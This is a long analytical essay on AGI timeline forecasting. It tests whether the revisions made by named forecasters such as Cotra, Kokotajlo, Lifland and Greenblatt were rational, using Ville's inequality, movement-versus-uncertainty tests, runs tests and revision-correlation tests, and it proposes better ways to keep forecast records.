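The forecaster already thought a frighteningly capable model was 80% likely, so news accounts for little of their jump from 18% to 50%. Someone else could also profit from the inconsistency. Before the model arrives, the forecaster would agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30, with the sale going through only if the model proves frighteningly capable. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, but when the time comes they would value it at $50.

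Carlsmith suggests imagining the expected model in detail and adopting now the opinion one would have once it arrives. This only makes sense if the later opinion deserves trust. Someone with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but they should not raise their estimate before leaving home. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more, and says that this must apply equally if his future self is less afraid.

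Mowshowitz's complaint that many of the November 2026 revisions were overdue rests on the same idea. Anyone who expected METR to confirm what Anthropic was already saying had no reason to wait for METR's report. He also thought some people were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility.

Carlsmith uses the limit on how far a probability can be expected to grow mainly to argue against people who dismiss the risk. If someone puts the risk at 1% but thinks a new model or a group of worried experts is fairly likely to move them to 10%, then 1% is too low.

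But Carlsmith warns against using the same rule to resist a revision. A former sceptic who now finds 20% reasonable might stay lower because, given their old number, such a large move should have been almost impossible. Carlsmith thinks the old number was more likely wrong. He imagines someone who, pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. The estimate has risen ten-billion-fold without any new evidence, but this only shows that people don't have precise beliefs about such things. Carlsmith more than doubled his own 5% estimate of AI catastrophe soon after publishing it, and would rather say "oops" than look for evidence that justifies the whole change.

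He suspects that people revise late more because of embarrassment, status and group loyalty than out of respect for their earlier probabilities. Cotra's account of her reputation supports this. If they are right, ridiculing forecasters for changing their minds makes the next revision more likely to come late.

### The advice to "just update all the way"

Connor Leahy, who campaigns about the dangers of AI, has advised people whose opinions keep moving in one direction to "just update all the way". Conservation of expected evidence, the rule this advice resembles, requires only that a forecaster's current probability match the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Carlsmith gives the example of a candidate whose chance of winning has risen steadily to 95%. Following that trend to its end would mean going to 100% and ignoring the 5% chance that the candidate loses.

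It is also unclear how far a forecaster would have to move an AGI date to update "all the way", because forecasters usually learn where a series of revisions was heading only after it has stopped. Kokotajlo's plotted median fell by about twenty years during 2020, from 2050 to 2030. Another year at that rate would have put it around 2010, which had already passed.

Some forecasters keep revising in one direction until they have caught up with evidence that others already have. One participant in an online debate about Leahy's advice suggested that newcomers to the field start with surveys of experts, which give late dates, and then move earlier as they learn more. Someone who extrapolated these newcomers' revisions would arrive at a date that is too early.

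The advice works best when a forecast depends on a single obstacle. If someone expects AGI to be far away only because they think language models cannot do mathematics, and the models then learn to do it, they should abandon the late date rather than defend a slightly weaker version of it. Lifland's doubts in 2022 were less simple. He was sceptical that scaling up GPT-style models would lead to AGI, and the MATH result weakened that view without refuting it. Outsiders can rarely tell such cases apart because few forecasters publish their full reasoning the way Cotra did in her spreadsheet.

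Another participant doubted that most people whose fears keep growing base their estimates on any model, since survey respondents give very different dates when the same question is reworded. Someone else replied that the survey was too narrow to show this, and the participant partly agreed.

### Whether a run of surprises justifies an extra shift

In 2022, readers asked Lifland whether forecasters who keep erring in the same direction should change their forecasts by more than each surprising result warrants on its own. One commenter argued that since AI had beaten all the benchmark forecasts, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. The commenter also wanted Lifland to rely less on his own theories and more on how long other great technical challenges had taken. The commenter got a median of about 35 years from a rough collection of examples, and thought the fast progress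 in AI should shorten that estimate.

Lifland replied that he had only a few data points. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters made the opposite error, expecting more progress than occurred. He considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh that analysis. He agreed that an outside view was sensible for such distant events, and noted that his median was already down to 28 years.

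Lifland's later revisions support the commenter, but they are only further forecasts. Steinhardt's next predictions can be compared with results. In July 2022, after the surprise, he forecast the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU, so shifting further upward would have made his MATH forecast worse. Lifland's corrected date for an Olympiad gold medal was still far too late, which suggests that one correction can be enough for a one-year forecast but much too small for a longer one.

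The commenter's argument is strongest when the surprises share a cause that will persist. Lifland's retrospective has an example from outside AI. He kept underestimating new waves of COVID because he used a simple model of herd immunity, which predicted that infections would die out and gave too little weight to reinfection and to variants that spread faster or escaped vaccines. The same fault caused each error, so he had good reason to expect to underestimate the next wave too. Finding the fault is better than adding a fixed correction to each forecast, but the correction still helps if the forecaster can't find the fault.

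In a simple model, how far a forecaster should move their median depends heavily on whether the surprises are independent. Suppose they think that lasting bias in their forecasts is typically half as large as the random error in a single one. After n independent surprises, they should attribute a share n/(n + 4) of the average surprise to bias. If milestones arrive 40% faster than forecast, ten independent results give a share of 71%. Applying that share to the logarithm of the speed-up moves a median that was seven years away about a year and a half closer. If the ten results carry only as much information as two independent ones, the share is 33% and the median moves by about nine months. Dividing seven years by 1.4, which attributes the whole surprise to bias, would move it by two years.

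Surprises about AI are far from independent. Todd's low forecasts for mathematics and coding and Cotra's for time horizons all depended on whether the faster trend would last. The calculation also assumes that a bias about benchmarks carries over to AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains why it may not. Some people expect AGI late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, but others expect fast progress and think benchmarks are a poor measure of how close AGI is. A surprisingly high score should change the second group's AGI dates much less.

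The direction of the surprises has also changed. Forecasters overestimated progress on several benchmarks in 2025, and Epoch AI concluded that forecasters as a whole should not revise much in response. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video about why many experts had moved to later dates, and says opinion shifted again before it came out. A forecaster who had moved their date back by an extra amount because of the disappointments of 2025 would have done so just as evidence for earlier dates was accumulating.

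In August 2026, Cotra declined to raise her probabilities for the most extreme milestones mechanically, although AI was ahead of her predictions. One reason she gave was that her ten tasks were easy to specify, but she knew this in January, so her forecasts should already have allowed for it. Her results for each area support her decision more strongly. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, while logistics and video were roughly on track. AI was still far from organising a wedding, which she attributed to poor reliability and judgement. Automating AI research probably requires good reliability and judgement too, so fast progress in mathematics is limited evidence about it.

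Even if she had kept her January probability of 10% for near-full automation of AI research, she would have been taking the surprise into account, because still giving 10% in August meant expecting faster progress than she had in January. If she had spread the 10% evenly over the year, only about 4% would have remained by mid-August without any other news. The probability would have fallen less if she had expected most of the risk in the final months, which seems likely because AI was improving.

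In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates sharply earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. An extra shift in August would have anticipated the direction of that revision, but the main evidence for it was a measurement of how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers, which the ten tasks did not provide.

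## What statistical tests can and cannot extract from the records

It is hard to check why a forecaster moved late, because nobody else knows what pressures they felt or which arguments they heard. Statistical tests avoid this problem by using only the forecast numbers. Economists and statisticians developed these tests for subjects such as elections, inflation and oil prices. The results below are new calculations that apply them to published AGI forecasts, not findings from the papers that introduced the tests.

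### How high a probability should ever climb

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often a rational forecaster's probability can rise by a large factor. If the forecaster now gives an event probability p, the chance that they will ever give it q or more is at most p/q. Carlsmith's limit on x-fold increases is the same result. The last column of the table gives p/q for five forecasts that rose.

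| Forecast | Earlier probability | Later probability | Highest chance of such a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, TAI by 2030 | 8% (2020) | 15% (2022) | 53% |
| Cotra, TAI by 2036 | 15% (2020) | 35% (2022) | 43% |
| Kokotajlo, human-machine parity by 2040 | 30% (2018) | 40% (2020) | 75% |
| Greenblatt, full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | 15% (August 2025) | 26% (early 2026) | 58% |
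| Kokotajlo's model, AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026 | Under 4% (August 2026) | About 50% (November 2026) | 8% |

Cotra's rise for 2036 is unremarkable on its own, since a rational forecaster could have had up to a 43% chance of making it. Only the last row looks suspicious. Its 50% is an assumption, based on Lifland and colleagues using 1.7 as their central estimate after METR's report. The 4% came from a computer model, so it left out any doubts Kokotajlo had about the model. The authors also highlighted this forecast because it had gone wrong, and forecasts chosen for that reason usually look bad.

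The limit in Greenblatt's row depends heavily on the starting point. It is 96% when measured from January 2025, when his probability was 25%. It is 58% when measured from his lowest published figure, but nobody could have known that figure was the lowest until he raised his probability again.

The inequality covers every future revision, so a reader can check it as often as they like without raising the risk of a false alarm. But the probability it gives is never below the starting forecast. If human-machine parity arrives by 2040, Kokotajlo's 2018 forecast will have risen from 30% to 100%, but a rational forecaster could have up to a 30% chance of making the same rise. The inequality also cannot detect when a forecaster revises too little.

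### Whether a forecaster moves more than they learn

A forecaster who keeps changing their mind should, on average, become more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this idea into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

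In their example, someone watches two coin tosses and estimates the probability that both will be heads, starting at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to zero, a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50%, and the second toss then moves it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. This equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, all of which is resolved by the end.

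When Cotra raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%, her movement, which is the square of the change, was 0.20², or 0.04. Her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), rose from 0.1275 to 0.2275, so the reduction in uncertainty was −0.10. Movement therefore exceeded uncertainty reduction by 0.14. For a rational forecaster, this difference is zero on average.

That looks like a sign of excessive movement, but the algebra shows otherwise. If p is the old probability and q the new one, the excess is

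(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

For Cotra the excess is 0.20 × 0.70, or 0.14. The second factor depends only on her starting probability and is positive for anyone who starts below 50%, so any rise from below 50% gives a positive excess and any fall gives a negative one. For a single revision, the test measures only the direction and size of the change. From exactly 50% the excess is always zero, so Legg's next revision will pass the test whatever it is.

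Over several revisions, a positive excess usually suggests overreaction and a negative one underreaction. This reading can fail for a forecaster who starts low and rises. Suppose two people both go from 15% to 35%. One responds too slowly and stops at 25% on the way, for an excess of 0.12. The other overreacts, jumps to 55% and comes back, for an excess of 0.30. Both results are positive, so the sign does not distinguish the two mistakes. A third person who updated perfectly from a starting probability that was too low would also tend to rise, so the test cannot separate a bad start from bad updating. This limits what it can show about Cotra, whose critics mostly objected to her starting assumptions.

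The sign can also mislead once the answer is known. In the earlier example of an AI stall, a rational forecaster who sees no stall goes from 33% to 100% in five steps. Their movement is only 0.10, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.22, because they were lucky. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove that, for this reason, very small movement on a single question can never be enough to reject rationality.

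Movement on a single question can be statistically significant, but only if it is extreme. By their formula, a forecaster who starts at 15% must accumulate movement of about 1.95 before the result is significant at the 5% level. Cotra would need about 49 revisions the size of her 2022 one to reach that total.

For a test that pools several forecasts, they recommend a total movement of at least 3. The three forecasters' recorded changes for a fixed milestone and deadline add up to only about 0.07: Cotra's for 2036, Kokotajlo's from 30% to 40% for 2040, and Greenblatt's two for the end of 2028. The test also can't use average dates alone. An average date of 2040 could have a 99% chance of moving to 2035 if it also had a 1% chance of moving to 2535. To judge whether an average date moves too much, one also needs to know how widely the forecaster spreads probability around it.

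Larger studies suggest that we shouldn't assume forecasters update too slowly. Augenblick and Rabin analysed more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) uses an experiment and data from betting and financial markets to show that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An AGI forecaster could overreact to each new benchmark score and underreact to several years of steady progress. A test based on total movement would miss both errors if they cancelled out.

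### The order of earlier and later moves

Kokotajlo's record looks odd mainly because moves in the same direction are clustered. His median moved earlier four times from 2018 to 2022, then later four times up to January 2026, then earlier three times. These 11 changes contain three runs, or unbroken series of moves in one direction. A runs test estimates how often so few runs would occur by chance.

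Seven earlier moves and four later ones can come in 330 orders. Two of these have two runs and nine have three. If all orders are equally likely, the chance of three runs or fewer is 11/330, or about 3%.

The result would normally count as statistically significant, but it depends on treating each published statement as a separate change. Kokotajlo's median was "about 2030" in November 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, and these two statements might report the same revision. Merging these and other neighbouring statements quickly weakens the result.

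| How to count the changes | Earlier | Later | Chance of three runs or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change separately | 7 | 4 | 3% |
| Merge November 2025 with January 2026 | 7 | 3 | 8% |
| Also merge April 2026 with August 2026 | 6 | 3 | 11% |
| Also merge November 2020 with August 2021 | 5 | 3 | 14% |
| Treat each unbroken series as one change | 2 | 1 | 100% |

The test also assumes that the chance of moving the median to an earlier date stays the same over time. A constant 80% chance would satisfy this assumption, since every order with the same number of earlier moves would still be equally likely. But in practice the chance can change. In 2018, when Kokotajlo's median was about 2070, a quiet year should hardly have affected it. By January 2025 his median was 2027, and a quiet year would have pushed it noticeably later.

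Suppose a rational forecaster had an 80% chance of moving their date earlier in each of the first four revisions, later in each of the next four, and earlier in each of the last three. The chance of exactly Kokotajlo's sequence would be 0.8¹¹, or 9%, compared with 0.05% if the odds were even every time. Nobody knows what his real odds were, so the 3% figure is only weak evidence of a mistake. It is weaker still because the three blocks were visible before anyone chose a test that would detect them.

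Lifland's record has the same three-part pattern, with eight earlier moves and two later ones if we ignore the tiny change of January 2026. The probability of three or fewer runs is then 10/45, or 22%. The test is useless for Cotra because her comparable medians only moved earlier, and a record with no later moves can have only one order. The runs test therefore cannot detect the one-way revisions that first made people suspicious of AGI forecasters.

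A simpler test that counts the moves in each direction could detect them. If earlier and later moves are equally likely, the probability of six moves in the same direction is 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3%. Cotra has published at most four moves, and they don't all concern the same milestone. The test also assumes that a median is equally likely to move in either direction, which rational updating does not guarantee.

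### Whether one revision predicts the next

Economists more often look for a correlation between successive revisions. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast weakly efficient if nobody could use its past revisions to predict its next one or its eventual error. To test this, a researcher collects successive forecasts of one event, such as inflation in a particular year, and fits

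next revision = a + b × last revision + error

If the forecasts are efficient, both a and b are zero. A positive b means a rise tends to follow a rise, which economists usually take as a sign that forecasters are smoothing their revisions instead of moving all at once. They usually take a negative b as a sign of overreaction, according to Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues (2013). Nordhaus applied 51 tests to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation.

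Kokotajlo's AGI median moved by roughly −20, −20, −1, −2, +1, +1.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5 years between 2018 and April 2026. We can estimate the correlation between successive changes by multiplying each change by the next, adding the products and dividing by the sum of the squared changes. This gives 422/811, or 0.52, but the apparent strong smoothing comes mostly from one pair of changes, the two twenty-year falls between 2018 and November 2020, which contribute 400 of the 422. Those falls rest on the weakest dates in his record. Without the two falls, the correlation is 0.16.

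Neither figure is strong evidence, because chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.33 in either direction with nine revisions and about 0.38 with seven. A researcher needs about 30 revisions for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and nearly 90 to detect one of 0.3. A forecaster who revised every quarter would take seven and a half years to make 30 revisions and about 22 years to make nearly 90.

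Economists get around short records by pooling them. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 revisions from four major forecasters and the consensus forecast. In *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, Clements (1997) pooled forecasts of different events when each event had only a few.

*Evaluating the Efficiency of the FOMC's New Economic Projections* (Arai 2014) had only 8 to 13 revisions for each year that US central bank policymakers forecast. In simulations, pooling six target years made slow adjustment easier to detect. The policymakers' unemployment forecasts for 2010 and 2011 had correlations of 0.53 and 0.48, while those from a survey of professional forecasters were close to zero. But most of the strongest results came from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, and Arai warns that such a turbulent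 period may not be a fair test.

Pooling works less well for AGI. A researcher could treat AGI by 2030, by 2035 and by 2040 as three separate questions, but the same news would move all three probabilities together. Arai's tests of direction also assume that an efficient forecast is equally likely to rise or fall, which is false when the possible revisions are skewed.

Forecasters who repeat the same date are also hard to test. Arai gives each unchanged forecast a random sign, repeats this 100 times and averages the results. For Legg's unchanged 50% by 2028, the test would run entirely on random signs. Lahiri's *The Nordhaus Test with Many Zeros* instead assumes that the forecaster's view has changed too little to show up in the forecast. Lahiri found that economic forecasters who revised their numbers did no better than those who didn't, so keeping a number fixed is not in itself a sign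 of poor forecasting.

### Which forecasters get into a comparison

One way to get more data is to compare more people. A comparison from April 2026 plotted everyone its author could find who had made at least two dated AGI forecasts with some indication of uncertainty and a roughly similar definition of AGI. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier, although the researcher Tamay Besiroglu was an exception. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their dates moved them earlier.

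To make the chart readable, the author assigned each forecast to one of four dates, often months from when the forecaster made it, and converted different kinds of uncertainty range into 80% ranges, partly by guesswork. The author also admitted that some milestones, such as a superhuman coder and the automation of 99% of remote work, were only arguably similar. The chart therefore shows the direction of the revisions more reliably than their size.

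The forecasters with recorded revisions are also a selected group. People who published only one forecast are missing, and they may have seen no reason to change it. The largest revisions also attract the most attention. If five independent forecasters each had a 43% chance of making a rise in probability as large as Cotra's for 2036, the chance that at least one would do so is 94%. Testing only that forecaster would mean selecting the person with the most extreme luck of the five.

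A record with gaps can still be tested. As Augenblick and Rabin point out, if a forecaster publishes only every other revision, each published change combines the evidence from two periods, and the rule about movement and uncertainty still holds. The record becomes biased when a forecaster publishes moves in one direction but not the other. A forecaster whose friends all expect AGI soon might do this without noticing, and their public record would then drift even if their private opinions did not.

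### Many forecasters, the same news

The forecasters in the April comparison also provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasters would. Ten independent people, each equally likely to move either way, would have a 0.2% chance of all moving in the same direction, but ten people who responded correctly to the same event would be certain to do so. Under a standard formula, n forecasters whose revisions have a correlation of r provide as much evidence as n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. For example, ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

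Greenblatt's record shows how closely the revisions were linked. He gives probabilities for fixed dates, so his numbers are among the easiest to compare. In January 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. By August he had lowered these to 15% and 45%.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) shows why we cannot tell from a trend alone whether a forecaster should move his dates earlier or later. METR's time horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run. But the forecaster had thought that progress might be much faster still, with models reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. When that didn't happen, he moved his AGI dates later, even though progress had sped up.

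The same results made him more confident that fast progress would last, which partly offset the disappointment for 2033. This may be why his probability for 2033 fell by five points while his probability for 2029 fell by ten. A researcher who tested only the 2033 forecast would find a revision half as large as the one for 2029.

In early 2026 he nearly doubled his probability for the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* lists among his reasons that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had beaten his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then beat them again. Opus 4.6 also led Kokotajlo to lower his requirement for an AC and showed that Cotra's January forecast of time horizons was too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Treating these as three independent surprises would count Opus 4.6 three times.

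Over more than a year, Greenblatt's probability of full automation by the end of 2028 went from 25% to 15% and then back up to about 26%. His movement was 0.022 and his uncertainty rose by 0.005, for an excess of 0.027. The first revision contributed −0.05 to that excess and the second contributed +0.077, so the two nearly cancel out.

A small change in definition would have doubled the excess. He also gave a 30% chance of a slightly easier milestone, at which a company would rather lose everyone who works on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020, and using 30% as the last number raises the excess to 0.055. He described his views as not very stable on reflection, and said he had moved towards later dates in the previous week just by thinking more about the question. Random error in the reported numbers adds about twice its variance to each step's excess. If his reported probabilities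 typically vary randomly by five points, that adds about 0.01 over two steps, more than a third of the original excess.

METR's study of Anthropic had an even wider effect in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it had moved many people towards earlier dates. Lifland and colleagues called it their biggest source of evidence, and all of them moved their dates. A statistical test should count these changes as one revision, however many people made it. But shared news does not show that everyone responded correctly, since a whole group can overlook the same evidence and then catch up on the same day.

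### Records that would allow a better test

Forecasters could make future records much easier to test, starting by forecasting the same milestone each time. Readers can't reliably convert a forecast for one milestone into a forecast for another, even when the same person gives both. Greenblatt's medians for the easier research milestone and for TED-AI were about three and a half years apart, but he expected to wait only about 1.75 years for TED-AI if the research milestone arrived before 2035. The gap between the medians is larger because each stage has a small chance of taking very long, and because he expected a shorter wait if the research milestone came early.

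The assumptions behind the forecast need to stay fixed too. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Some of its members already assumed this, but the project's supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for government action and other delays. A forecaster who makes such a change should publish forecasts under both the old and new assumptions at least once, so that readers can subtract the effect of the change.

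Forecasters should also publish on a schedule, including when nothing has changed. The AI Futures Project planned quarterly updates for 2026, but the second was delayed to August. Each update should give probabilities for the same deadlines, such as the end of 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2050, plus the probability of "never". In April, a reader asked the project for something similar, a record of how its whole distributions had changed over time. With those numbers, nobody would have to infer a median from a single probability, as the project did for Kokotajlo's forecasts from 2018 and early 2020.

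Forecasters would add the most information to the records by predicting their own next forecast. They would list the probabilities they might give next quarter and how likely they are to give each one. If the average of those probabilities, weighted by likelihood, differs from today's forecast, they should move to that average now. This check finds a foreseeable revision before it happens and doesn't require a long record.

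A forecaster could also solve the problem with medians by giving a full distribution for next quarter's median date. A reader could later see where the actual median fell within it. Over many quarters, the actual medians should be spread evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts, whether or not earlier moves are more likely than later ones. After 15 quarters, an average at the 65th percentile instead of the expected 50th would be about two standard errors too high.

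AGI forecasters have come close to making such predictions. In April, another reader asked the AI Futures Project how sensitive its dates were to future events. The project replied that it would move to much earlier dates if METR's trend were very obviously speeding up. This prediction would have been testable if the project had also given the probability of such a speed-up and the date it would move to.

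More short-term questions would provide the movement that Augenblick and Rabin's test needs. Cotra's ten tasks for 2026 are a good start. At a probability of 80% or 20%, each has an initial uncertainty of 0.16, so the ten should produce about 1.6 of movement by the time she knows all the answers. Nineteen such tasks would reach the recommended total of 3, if she published her changing probabilities along the way. They would test how she updates on AI progress in general, but not whether she is right about AGI.

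An organiser could reduce selection bias by recruiting a panel before anyone knows which way the next revisions will go, and by including people who expect AGI late and people who seldom change their minds. When one event moves most of the panel, the organiser should count their revisions as one observation. But even a panel that started in January 2027 would make only three quarterly revisions before the end of that year, and Lifland and colleagues think an SAR will probably have arrived by then.
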